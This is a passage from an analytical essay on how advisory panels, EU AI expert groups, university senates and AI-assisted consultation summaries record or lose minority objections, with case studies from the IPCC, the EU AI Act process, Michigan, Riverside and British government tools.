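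The range was for the 2090s, so the later observations Dang mentions can only test the pace of the rise so far. In 2012 the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that sea level had risen by about 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate for the same years was 2.0. The gap supports the critics, although ice sheets were only one cause of it.

The sixth assessment, in 2021, handled the same risk quite differently. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, where "likely" in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%. It added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if poorly understood processes made the ice sheets collapse faster. This projection was based partly on a survey of ice-sheet experts. The report labelled it "low confidence" and drew it as a separate dashed line on the main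 chart.

This is close to what Oppenheimer and colleagues had asked for, but it is hard to say how much their article contributed. Ice-sheet models had improved, and the 2013 report had already included some rapid ice loss. Oppenheimer was also one of the two lead coordinators of the sea-level chapter in a 2019 IPCC special report.

The IPCC's rules would have allowed some of this in 2007. They say that authors should represent differing scientific views in the document, and that disagreements about policy or procedure are recorded in the minutes of the panel's sessions. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, praises the IPCC for reaching agreement by argument instead of votes and for reporting alternative interpretations where it cannot agree. The sea-level case shows that such a rule depends on how authors apply it, since they can represent a differing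 view in a note under a table or as a line on the chart that ministers will see.

Publishing a separate high estimate is probably the best way to record a disagreement about a quantity. Readers in 2021 could learn about the possible two metres of sea-level rise without a lone glaciologist having to sign anything or fall out with colleagues. But outsiders cannot tell how many authors took that possibility seriously.

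### Red lines in the EU's AI guidelines

The main dispute in the High-Level Expert Group on AI was about what nobody should be allowed to do. The Commission had asked the group for voluntary ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were asked to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never accept. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that Metzinger and Bergmann ran workshops and drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are.

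The final guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Metzinger blamed the group's many industry members. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC singled out the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Companies held 23 of the 52 seats, or 26 with their lobby associations, and ethicists held four. Smuha replies in effect that the consensus rule stopped any one camp from imposing its views, and that members often did not divide by camp on the most controversial points. But Smuha's examples of such points are general AI and a principle of "beneficence", not the red lines. A consensus rule also makes it easier to remove words than to insert them, since every bloc can refuse language it cannot accept.

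Part of this process is public because the High-Level Expert Group on AI published a draft for consultation in December 2018. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed the disputed uses under the milder heading "critical concerns" and acknowledged that "we did not reach agreement" on how serious they were. Official documents rarely include such an admission. The group then asked the public to comment on the point.

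Three weeks before the final text came out, Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that the guidelines no longer had non-negotiable red lines and were "strongly industry-dominated". In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", though still the best in the world. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment. Metzinger signed a document he thought flawed and took his objection to the press, where it reached far more people than an annex would have.

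His complaint was a little too strong. The final guidelines still describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and say that developers should not go ahead with a system in a form that allows no ethically acceptable trade-off. But the group dropped the list of particular uses to which this applies, so a company can agree that dignity is absolute without changing any of its products.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, five years after the guidelines, and it does prohibit some uses of AI. The table compares these prohibitions with the four uses on Metzinger and Bergmann's list.

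| Proposed red line | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | AI Act, as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | A concern, with transparency and ideally a right to opt out | Banned where it leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Identification by facial recognition | A strong concern without consent or a clear legal basis | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions; untargeted collection of face images banned |
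| Covert AI systems | People should know, or be able to check, that they face a machine | Allowed, with a duty to disclose |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a common legal position | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

The Act also prohibits practices that were not on the list, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Roughly one and a half of the four red lines became law, but there is no good evidence that the objection caused this. When the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, ethics experts from the group wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that it had mostly ignored the group's proposals. The Act's recitals refer to the 2019 guidelines, but only for their general principles.

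Access Now, a digital rights organisation, also urged the Commission to set red lines in its response to the guidelines. Dozens of civil society groups did the same in an open letter in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act with its first list of bans. Throughout this period, China's social credit system and police use of facial recognition were also in the news. Metzinger's public dissent may have helped to keep the phrase "red lines" in circulation, but its effect was probably no greater than that. The expert group's own policy recommendations of June 2019, published two months after the guidelines, called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals, so the members who had wanted a prohibition got the group to recommend one.

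Metzinger also accused the companies of "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation. If this was a prediction that the guidelines would replace law, it turned out wrong, because a binding law followed, but nobody can check whether the guidelines delayed that law.

A second disagreement in the group got even less space. Metzinger and others wanted a section on long-term risks, including AI that becomes conscious, makes moral judgments of its own or improves itself beyond human control. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. According to Smuha, members were still arguing about it in the last hour of the last meeting. A footnote in the final text says that "some of us" think such things could be long-term risks and that "many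 others consider this unrealistic".

That footnote gives no names, numbers or reasons. The December draft had explained the concern, warning that a general AI that repeatedly improved itself might stop sharing human values even if its designers had built them in carefully. By 2024 lawmakers had a related worry, and the Act's recitals on the most capable models mention problems of control and models that copy themselves. To learn what the minority feared in 2019, readers have to consult the superseded draft. If the group had not needed to consult the public, there might be no written record of the argument.

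### How current AI panels report disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is the closest AI equivalent of an IPCC assessment. Bommasani describes its first full edition, from January 2025, as a synthesis of evidence by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and argues that it should not also try to form a consensus. The second edition, published in February 2026, also synthesizes evidence without trying to form a consensus. Where researchers disagree, it reports the range of opinion in the text. For example, it notes that economists differ over whether new jobs will make up for those that AI replaces, and that experts differ greatly over how likely people are to lose control of AI systems.

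Stating that some experts think a risk implausible and others think it serious is honest, and it suits a report whose writers never had to agree. But a minister who reads this cannot tell whether the split is even or nineteen to one, or which side the evidence has favoured since the previous edition. A survey of the contributors, with the results printed by question, would supply this information without anyone having to write a dissent.

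The EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Act requires an alert to set out the facts and the reasons for concern, but not how many members disagreed or why, though the panel could choose to include this. A record of the disagreement would help the AI Office decide whether to investigate a company, and the company would want to see it too. Members must publish declarations of their interests, so outsiders could judge a signed dissent better than they can judge an anonymous comment in JTC 21.

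The UN's scientific panel has so far relied on a general disclaimer that its members need not endorse every point. The EU expert group put a similar statement on the first page of its 2019 guidelines. Such a disclaimer doesn't show whether members disagreed over minor wording or over whether AI might escape human control. Dignum, who in 2019 was prepared to leave a group over the long-term risks section, was among those who asked the UN panel in 2026 to explain how it treats minority positions.

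Having several panels gives minority objections some protection, since an estimate that one panel drops may appear in another's report. This works only if the panels do not share most of their members and sources. Bommasani worries, however, that parallel efforts would fragment a scientific consensus on AI policy, and proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, lead in forming one.

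### When a visible minority adds credibility

Panels often hide disagreement because they expect it to reduce public trust. The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in 2010 that it can increase trust instead. According to Miller's summary in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, they start from the idea that a group tests a claim properly only if some members really believe the alternative. This fits the experiments in which sincere dissenters helped groups more than devil's advocates did. But a group with sincere dissenters may well not reach agreement. If outsiders trust only unanimous groups, they will favour those that tested their claims least or hid their disagreement.

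Beatty and Moore therefore want a group to seek agreement instead that the discussion was adequate and that the majority's conclusion may stand as the group's view. They call this a meta-consensus, a term that Dryzek and Niemeyer used for agreement about which values are at stake. A minority that says "we still think this is wrong, but they heard us out" gives outsiders a good reason to trust the majority, because the people with the most cause to complain about the process have vouched for it.

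In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that disagreement among experts is evidence that they are making up their own minds. If 97 of 100 specialists accept a theory, a layperson has some reason to think that the 97 were free to reject it, whereas if all 100 accept it, they might be following a leader or protecting their careers. On this view, a vote of eleven to one for the chatbot could be better evidence that it works than a unanimous one. This assumes that all else is equal, which it rarely is, and a committee of twelve gives much weaker evidence of independence than a whole scientific field.

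The three cases only partly fit Beatty and Moore's argument. The five dissenters on the blood pressure panel argued about evidence and did not accuse their colleagues of ignoring them, so their dissent made it easier to believe that the majority had reached its view after a real argument. Metzinger signed the EU guidelines, which gave them formally unanimous support, and then told the public that industry had dominated the process. Omitting a minority statement did not make the guidelines more credible. Miller doubts whether the proposal is realistic, and the EU case suggests one reason: people who lose an argument over values often think the group's membership decided it.

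The opposite worry is false balance, because a panel that prints every minority statement gives companies an official place to publish manufactured doubt. Miller reports that the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner propose that scientific dissent does harm if four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the majority's claim would have severe consequences, the dissenters' research breaks accepted standards, the dissenters tolerate risks to the public more readily than risks to producers, and those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

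If the majority on the chatbot panel had concluded that the filter was unsafe, and a member employed by the vendor had dissented based on a trial with no comparison group, all four conditions would hold. The nurse's dissent in the original case and the blood pressure minority's dissent meet none of the last three. The conditions work less well for disagreements about values, because the industry members who opposed red lines were not presenting research.

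Somebody on the panel would still have to apply such a test, and that person would probably belong to the majority. It seems safer to let every dissenter publish and to print how many members signed, out of how many, and who employs them, so that readers can discount a bad dissent. A count such as "five of 17" also guards against false balance, whereas either side could exaggerate the 2019 footnote's "some of us" and "many others."

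## How universities record opposition to their AI decisions

University senates usually publish how many people disagreed, which the EU's expert group did not, but they are worse at recording why. Because a senate often only advises, the majority that passes a resolution can also end up on the losing side if the administration does something else.

### From task force to decision

An AI policy often starts when the provost, a university's chief academic officer, appoints a task force. In January 2026, MIT's leaders asked a committee of students, faculty and staff to propose an AI use policy (MIT, 2026). After five months, the committee reported "a strong shared view". Its members may well have agreed, but a committee that had resolved its disagreements in private could have used the same phrase.

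The next stage, consultation, sometimes amounts to a briefing. The Observer's *Faculty senate discusses AI integration, reviews Ostermann appointment concerns* reports that a vice president at Notre Dame told the faculty senate in spring 2026 what a working group had concluded about AI. The conclusions were already shaping a grant application. The article reports no vote on them, and without a vote there is no count of opponents. Brown University's provost discussed a draft of the *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) with administrators, faculty and staff before publishing it. The provost's covering letter acknowledges "a wide range of perspectives", a phrase general enough to apply to any university.

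Universities can bypass these procedures when they buy software. Opponents of the University of Colorado's ChatGPT contract made their case in a letter. A letter preserves its writers' reasons in their own words, but nobody has to reply to it.

Where a senate does vote, the provost or the governing board usually still decides. At the University of Michigan, the bylaws let the senate make recommendations to the Board of Regents. The university's *Faculty Senate passes nine resolutions on wide range of topics* describes each resolution as advisory.

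### Michigan's demand for a comprehensive policy

On 3 November 2025 Silke-Maria Weineck, a professor of comparative literature, asked the University of Michigan Faculty Senate to demand a university-wide strategy on generative AI. The Faculty Senate's *Resolution Demanding a Comprehensive Policy Addressing the Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accuses the university of pushing AI tools on people with too little consultation. It lists six concerns: environmental damage, academic integrity, students' loss of skills, students' mental health, the university's spending and investments, and political interference in AI models. It also asks for town halls.

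The University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *University Senate Meeting* (2026) records a debate of about twelve minutes in which six people spoke from the floor and two had doubts. An engineering professor thought AI was developing too fast for a general policy and preferred to proceed piece by piece. A medical school speaker who used AI every day wanted a campus conversation but questioned the need for a central policy. The minutes name Weineck but identify the other speakers only by school.

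In the three-day electronic ballot that followed, 2,666 members voted yes, 429 voted no and 543 abstained. Turnout was 46.6%. Derek Peterson, who then chaired the senate, reported the result to the board in the University of Michigan's *Early November 2025 Faculty Governance update* (2025), writing that "86 percent of faculty" wanted a comprehensive policy. That figure excludes abstentions. The yes votes made up 73% of all ballots and came from about 34% of the senate's members. Peterson linked to the full results, but the update itself did not give the number of no votes.

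The senate circulated the official minutes of the debate on 24 April 2026, nearly six months later. In January, Kentaro Toyama, chair of the senate's academic affairs committee, had met with the provost and recommended several small task forces, each looking for teaching strategies with a single focused goal. This resembles the engineer's piecemeal approach, one of the losing arguments in the debate. The University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *Academic Affairs Advisory Committee (AAAC) Minutes* (2026) do not mention the engineer's speech, and Toyama may have arrived at the idea independently. Nobody at the January meeting could have looked up the engineer's argument in the official minutes, because the senate had not yet circulated them.

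### What the administration did

On 29 September, before the vote, Ravi Pendse, the vice president for information technology, announced that he and the provost, Laurie McCauley, would convene a working group on AI in education, to report by 30 April. According to Stout (2026), in *Report on Activities of Information Technology Committee for 2025-2026*, Pendse recommended waiting for the group's report before debating it. The resolution therefore did not cause the working group to be formed, although it may have influenced the group.

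Critics did get access. Senate leaders nominated members for the group, and one nominee, the political scientist Mika LaVaque-Manty, became its chair. McCauley discussed AI with Toyama's committee in January and February, and the committee agreed to send LaVaque-Manty a summary of the second discussion. In April, Pendse's department and the provost's office held a summit called "Everything That Is Wrong About AI". The department's report on the summit, *AI Summit Explores Challenges and Opportunities for “Leaders and Best”* (Michigan IT, 2026), includes a note that staff wrote it with help from the university's chatbot.

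The senate got a less complete answer on substance. The University of Michigan's *U-M Artificial Intelligence Committee Reports* describes a working group charged with integrating AI into teaching and considering when AI is inappropriate. This charge covers two of the resolution's six concerns, academic integrity and students' skills. On the environment, McCauley said another vice provost was engaged. On money, the technology committee heard that any endowment investment in OpenAI was separate from the technology department. Each answer may be accurate, but the senate had asked for one strategy and received partial replies from several offices. The minutes of these meetings contain no reply to the resolution as a whole.

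On 1 December, the leadership committee of the University of Michigan's Faculty Senate met a regent, Paul Brown, who thought that AI might suit some disciplines and not others at all. The senate's public *Minutes of Meeting* (2025) records his view. The committee then met the provost in closed session for 47 minutes, and the minutes record only that a discussion took place.

### The vote for AI-free zones

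In April 2026 the senate voted on a second, more specific motion. Its supporters wanted software that blocks AI during exams, more supervised rooms for students who need extra time, voluntary communities where students could live and work without easy access to AI, and compulsory training on the harms AI can do. They noted that the working group's charge was to integrate AI into teaching, and that some faculty had sound reasons for not doing so.

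The University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *University Senate Meeting April 27, 2026 Motions Vote Results* (2026) reports that 2,336 of 7,753 members took part, a turnout of 30.1%. The motion passed by 1,711 to 356, with 269 abstentions, so 22% of the membership voted for it. The share of yes and no votes cast against the motion was 17.2%, up from 13.9% in November, but this does not show that anyone changed their mind, because there were 1,300 fewer voters and the question was different.

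The working group had submitted its report by late June, but the administration had not yet released it, according to the June minutes of the University of Michigan Faculty Senate's leadership committee (*Senate Advisory Committee on University Affairs (SACUA) Minutes*, 2026). The university has since listed the report on its website. The introduction there names earlier university reports that the group reviewed but mentions neither senate resolution.

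The senate's leaders had meanwhile set up their own AI committee. To choose its priorities, Toyama, by then chair of the senate, asked faculty to pick up to three of thirteen themes. The survey received 269 responses, and AI-free spaces for exams and assignments were among the top three themes. This kind of survey shows what people want most but cannot record opposition, so someone who had voted against AI-free zones could only choose other themes.

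According to the University of Michigan Faculty Senate, members at the July meeting worried that both resolutions might be too much for one committee to cover in full, and suggested treating the demands as "subtext and/or as examples". The leadership committee approved the draft charge by seven votes to none on 31 August, nearly ten months after the first resolution. In this way, a majority's demands can lose priority even among the people who supported them.

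The counts also leave out people who are not in the senate. Michigan's senate consists of faculty, librarians, curators, some lecturers, deans and executive officers. If the university in the chatbot example had such a senate, neither the student representative nor the nurse without a faculty post could vote in it.

### Riverside's thirteen letters

The University of California's Academic Senate asked a workgroup to study AI in research, teaching and admissions. The senate's council unanimously endorsed the workgroup's report in December 2025, then sent it to the campuses for discussion. At Riverside, the senate chair asked committees to comment, and on 30 March 2026 Barish (2026) forwarded thirteen separate letters, unedited, to a new campus AI Council.

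The file also includes letters from three committees that had no comment. The information technology committee liked the report but found it too broad to act on. The humanities college strongly opposed using AI from companies that the university had not vetted. The natural sciences committee wanted the campus to set rules so that faculty would not have to, yet agreed that a uniform policy was premature. The medical school's committee warned against becoming dependent on Google, which has an agreement with the campus. Its letter begins by saying that the committee had reviewed a policy on donated bodies, a line evidently left over from another letter. An editor would have removed that line and might also have resolved the contradiction in the natural sciences committee's letter.

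Three of the five members of the committee on academic freedom were convinced that AI had written the workgroup's report, and considered it a misuse of faculty time to answer it themselves. They supported sending a response written by AI, which the committee attached to its reply. The other two members "did not voice any concerns", which could mean that they had no concerns about the report, that they had none about the reply, or that they said nothing at all. The reply therefore does not record a three-to-two vote on AI policy.

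The attached memo makes six criticisms and suggests that universities should sometimes prohibit AI instead of managing it. Several of the criticisms are reasonable. But nobody can tell whether the three members believe any of them, so the Council does not know whose objections it is supposed to answer. As with a devil's advocate, there may be nobody to persuade. (A week later the humanities college criticised campus guidance that recommended generative AI for writing committee memos.)

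Apart from that memo, the letters preserve disagreement unusually well, because no committee had to agree with any other. Disagreement within a committee is still recorded vaguely. The educational policy committee reports that "some members" thought the workgroup had understated AI's threat to higher education, without saying how many.

### Michigan State's resolution

Michigan State faculty objected to how the university was making its decision. In January 2026 a council of administrators and business leaders was about to recommend an elective course on AI and certificates in AI skills. The day before the announcement, some members of the faculty senate read a draft of the press release, which they were not allowed to share with other faculty. The senate voted 27 to 17 for a resolution asking the president to pause the plans until the usual curriculum committees had reviewed them.

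The State News's *MSU and business leaders recommend new AI-centered courses amid faculty dissent* (2026) reports why two members doubted the resolution. Matthew Brodhead wanted to wait until the recommendations were public, since the leadership seemed open to feedback. Rebecca Anthony supported a pause but thought the resolution unnecessary, because nobody had rejected the faculty's role in curriculum changes. Neither argued for the AI courses, so a reader who saw only the tally could be quite wrong to count seventeen supporters of the council's plan.

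The administration argued that the council had only made recommendations, which could not replace the normal process. The president told the senate that "nothing is etched in stone". Victor Rodriguez-Pereira, who teaches Spanish, replied that a public announcement would still set the agenda, as if the plans were in "semi dry clay". Both can be right, because the faculty kept their legal power to refuse the courses, but a refusal after a press release would look like obstruction.

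The MSU Faculty Senate posts adopted resolutions, minutes and recordings of recent meetings on its website. Recordings are the easiest way to preserve a losing argument in full, but viewers need to know which part to watch.

### What surveys show about opposition

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) surveyed 500 of its members at nearly 200 campuses. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), warns that uncritical adoption of AI threatens academic jobs and working conditions. According to Insight Into Academia's *AAUP Report Urges Faculty Oversight in AI Adoption Across Higher Education*, members worried that universities were bringing AI into teaching, research and administration, often without asking faculty.

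That complaint matches the Michigan cases, but the survey cannot show how common the problem is. It had an average of two or three respondents per campus, all of whom had joined an organisation that campaigns for faculty authority. Faculty who were content with their administration's handling of AI had less reason to join.

University surveys can instead understate opposition. The University of California's survey of AI use had a response rate of 6.85%, and its analysts classed 89% of faculty as "AI-engaged advocates" and the rest as disengaged or sceptical. The senate's workgroup rejected this classification in its report. A professor may happily use AI to search the literature and still fear what it does to first-year writing, so the label would count many critics as supporters.

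Heavy use of AI is poor evidence of consent. A newer AAUP report found that many professors who use AI do so grudgingly, to cope with shrinking support from their institutions, while others refuse on moral or practical grounds (Whitford, 2026, *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use*).

### How alike the policies have become

None of these surveys measures whether universities' rules are converging. The German study described earlier comes closer, but it traced references and overlaps among only 29 documents in one country. *What Are Universities Doing About AI?* (Saunders, 2026) collects task-force records from the United States that could be used for a comparison. The inventory first held 96 records from 74 institutions. After a reader noticed that some were missing, it was corrected to 100 reports from 77 institutions. The search program had looked for the word "report" and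 skipped pages that said "reports".

Saunders expects the reports to vary, because a task force appointed by a provost and a group convened by a senate are asked different questions and are accountable to different people. At Michigan, which has one of each, the provost's group was asked how to integrate AI, while the faculty who answered the senate's survey put AI-free spaces near the top.

Several universities take a similar approach to AI in the classroom, mainly by declining to impose a single rule. MIT's report includes sample syllabus policies that run from unrestricted use to strict prohibition. Brown's committee is drafting a range of templates, and California's workgroup would let departments choose anything from thorough use to an outright ban. This protects a minority in teaching, but it doesn't help people who object to a campus-wide licence, a data agreement or a computing centre,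 because those decisions apply to everyone.

Opposition also spreads by copying. Michigan's first resolution quotes the AAUP's warning, and its second cites device-free spaces at New York University. The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) relies on the AAUP's and the senate workgroup's reports to argue that AI should fall under the senate's authority. Counting similar resolutions can therefore be as misleading as counting similar policies.

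### Whether senates are too slow

Administrators can fairly say that AI changes faster than senates can act. MIT's committee wanted professors to be able to update their courses without "multi-committee, year-long review processes" (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). At the University of California, seventeen months passed between the final version of the workgroup's charge and Riverside's comments on its report. The workgroup observed that early advice to simply allow or forbid chatbots in a class had come to look "quaint".

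But committees appointed by administrators can be just as slow. Brown's took sixteen months from its charge to its final report. Riverside collected its thirteen letters within twelve weeks of the report's release, and keeping them intact took no extra time.

The other defence, that opponents were consulted, is largely true at Michigan. The provost listened to critics more than once, and one of the senate's own nominees led the working group. An administration may also consider an objection properly and still disagree. But the critics had no written answer that they could check against what they had asked. The University of Maine's *Motion Response* page lists memos in which the president replies to numbered senate motions and acknowledges receipt of those still awaiting a reply. The page does not identify any of the memos as being about AI, but the same method would have suited Michigan's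 six concerns.

### Review dates and old objections

Several universities expect to revise their AI rules. The University of Missouri's *MU Task Force on AI and the Learning Environment* recommends regular review of generative AI in teaching. Brown planned to spend autumn 2026 discussing whether it needs a university-wide baseline policy. Neither of Michigan's resolutions sets a date for reconsideration.

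Riverside has the firmest arrangement. Its AI Council must produce "living" guidelines and an annual report, which goes to the senate's autumn meeting. The Council must also assess the systemwide report, and it already has the thirteen letters about that report. But its charge does not require it to answer the letters, so it could report every year on new tools and guidance without consulting them.

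Some of the answers would be short. For example, the natural sciences committee asked whether people can safely enter confidential teaching evaluations into AI tools, a factual question that the Council could settle in a paragraph of its first annual report.

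## How summaries of comments drop minority views

Riverside's senate chair could forward all the letters unedited because there were only thirteen. A university or ministry that consults the public on a draft rule may receive thousands of replies, and the people who decide will mostly read a summary. Whoever writes it has to group the replies into a few themes, and can leave out an objection that only a few people raised.

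### From two thousand comments to a few themes

Analysts usually begin by reading some of the replies and listing the themes they find. They then go through the rest and count how many mention each theme. Minority views are most at risk when the list is made, because nobody counts a theme that isn't on it.

Suppose the university asks students and staff about the counselling chatbot and receives 2,000 replies. Eighty of them (4%) warn that the filter works badly in some languages. Twenty (1%) warn that students in crisis rarely use the words the filter looks for. An analyst makes the list of themes from a random sample of 50 replies.

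If a share *s* of the replies mentions a hazard, *n* randomly chosen replies all leave it out with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*, so an analyst who reads them has a 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n* chance of seeing it at least once. For 50 replies, this is about 87% for the warning about languages and 39% for the warning about vocabulary. The analyst would need to read nearly 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing the vocabulary warning. The *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), from Britain's Department for Transport, reports that the ministry's internal guidance recommends 100 to 200, which would give a chance of between 63% and 87%.

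Reading more replies doesn't help if the report leaves out rare themes. If the university reports only themes that appear in more than 5% of replies, it drops both warnings even when the analyst has read all 2,000.

### When counting misleads

Counting comments makes sense for preferences. If the university wants to know whether the service should open at eight or ten in the evening, it mostly needs to know how many people prefer each time, though the count is not a poll because people choose whether to reply. The vocabulary warning, however, is a claim about how the filter behaves, and the number of supporters doesn't affect whether it is true. One correct comment is enough, and, as in a hidden profile, it may come from the only person who knows the fact.

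The number of people who make a factual claim is some evidence of whether it is true. A report that the filter missed a message is more believable if it comes from twenty people independently than from one. But twenty copies of a campaign letter are little better evidence than one, and the university could settle the matter by testing the filter.

Some procedures don't depend on how many people raise a point. The project editor for a draft European standard proposes a response to every comment, and American courts expect federal agencies to answer every significant comment on a proposed regulation. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments on American regulations and used language models to match them to the provisions they discussed. The median provision that drew any comment drew two, so a popularity threshold would discard much of what the public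 said about particular provisions. Agencies agreed wholly or partly with 36% of the comments they answered, but that figure doesn't separate rare arguments from common ones.

### What AI summaries leave out

Language models can read every reply, which removes the sampling problem, but they still have to decide what to mention.

The Habermas Machine, an early and influential system from Google DeepMind, was designed to write statements that a whole group could accept. In tests published by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues in 2024, members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted group statements and chose the one it predicted the members would prefer. The members criticised that draft, and the system revised it. Participants, more than 5,000 in all, preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The researchers also found that successful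 statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

The chance to criticise the draft probably matters a great deal here, and people who reply to a consultation seldom get that chance. The aim was also different, since the statement was meant to be one that most members could endorse, which makes it poorly suited to conveying a warning that most of them don't share.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a set of opinions and human ratings for testing summaries, and used it to compare 18 models. To study minority views, the researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. Respondents also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Models summarised the replies, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how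 well each summary captured each opinion.

Summaries captured the views of self-described minorities less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For replies that a statistical method identified as unusual, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance does not explain the gaps. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models were only about 0.07 apart.

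The two ways of finding a minority picked out mostly different people. Those who saw themselves as a minority often wrote hesitantly. People with unusual arguments, such as one who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, often didn't know their arguments were unusual. A consultation that asks people to flag their own minority views would therefore miss many of those views.

A university cannot use these scores to judge whether the vocabulary warning would survive. They measure how closely a summary matches an opinion overall, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48). A summary could keep the nurse's general unease, omit the sentence about vocabulary and still score quite well. The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, have also since been surpassed.

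In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) show how a specific warning gets lost. They gave four models 1,260 comments on an American proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models identified supporters and opponents correctly about 93% to 96% of the time. But when the models chose their own themes, all four put a comment under the same theme only 1.4% of the time.

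A convenience store worker warned in a comment that stocking a fixed number of units would make perishable food spoil. One model labelled the comment "Inventory waste". The other three used versions of "small business impact" or "small store burden", which are accurate but leave out the checkable prediction that food would spoil.

The researchers then gave the models 17 categories that nutrition experts drew up, and full agreement rose to 30%. Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. That seems right, since models choosing from the same short list will agree more often whatever the comments contain. The models' choices matched the researchers' own theme labels only 41% to 70% of the time.

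Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, use the term "perspectival homogenization" for any step that unjustifiably removes or weakens relevant disagreement. They are writing about how developers build AI systems, for example by paying several people to label posts as hateful and keeping only the majority's label. Summaries of comments can have the same effect when a 5% cut-off removes a warning or a label such as "small business impact" weakens it.

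Their paper is a philosophical argument with no empirical tests. It explains why disagreement matters on factual questions, and not only on questions of taste or politics, as is commonly assumed. Dissent can improve factual answers because dissenters may have evidence that others lack. The paper asks developers to plan for disagreement before a task, during it and when they document the result. It doesn't claim that every disagreement deserves this, so someone still has to judge which ones are relevant.

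### The British government's tools

The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 replies. Its Incubator for AI, which builds software for ministries, has developed a tool called Consult. The tool generates a list of themes, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every reply.

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a test in which 125 people reviewed the themes Consult assigned to 87,738 answers about proposed changes to disability benefits. Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 73% of answers, while two reviewers checking the same answer were in exact agreement 65% of the time. Consult was about equally accurate for people with and without a disability.

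The evaluation provides less evidence about rare objections. To check whether Consult's errors would change officials' overall impression, the team compared how themes ranked by frequency, but it excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of answers. The team had a sensible reason for this, since a few errors can move a rare theme many places in the ranking.

Reviewers could also mark an answer "None of the above" if it made a substantive point that no theme covered, and they did so for 4.5% of answers. Incubator for AI reasonably took this low figure as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but 4.5% of the 70,738 answers in the main review is about 3,200 answers. If the university's twenty vocabulary warnings were in a group like this, someone would have to read through the answers to find them.

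Reviewers also started from Consult's answers, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. CAT, the transport department's separate tool, scored 0.75 out of 1 when people had assigned the themes independently and 0.93 when they corrected its work, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added themes. The two tests used different consultations, so starting from the tool's answers may not explain the whole difference.

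The Incubator for AI is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Reviewers typically spent about 20 seconds checking a reply. In that time they can confirm a theme, but they will rarely notice when a passing remark about vocabulary is the reply's most important point.

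### Whether the losers accept the result

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether people accept a loss more readily after hearing from others who took part. They had 181 Americans vote on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Each participant then saw a simulated decision that went against their vote.

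About half had first explored a display of other participants, with short biographies and recordings from interviews conducted by an AI system. These people trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood it better (by 0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it, though the evidence for this is weaker. They came to accept losing even though their views on the policies hardly changed. Being interviewed made people feel more heard but had little effect on their trust.

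The researchers could not tell whether the recordings, the biographies or the picture of overall support raised trust, and they did not compare the display with a written summary. They also chose which people each participant saw, so that the crowd would appear to oppose that participant's view. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but it means that the display raised trust in a result the researchers had fixed in advance. An institution could win the same trust by publishing its critics' voices and ignoring what they say. One participant still complained that the only explanation was that most people supported the proposal, and said, "That's not a reason".

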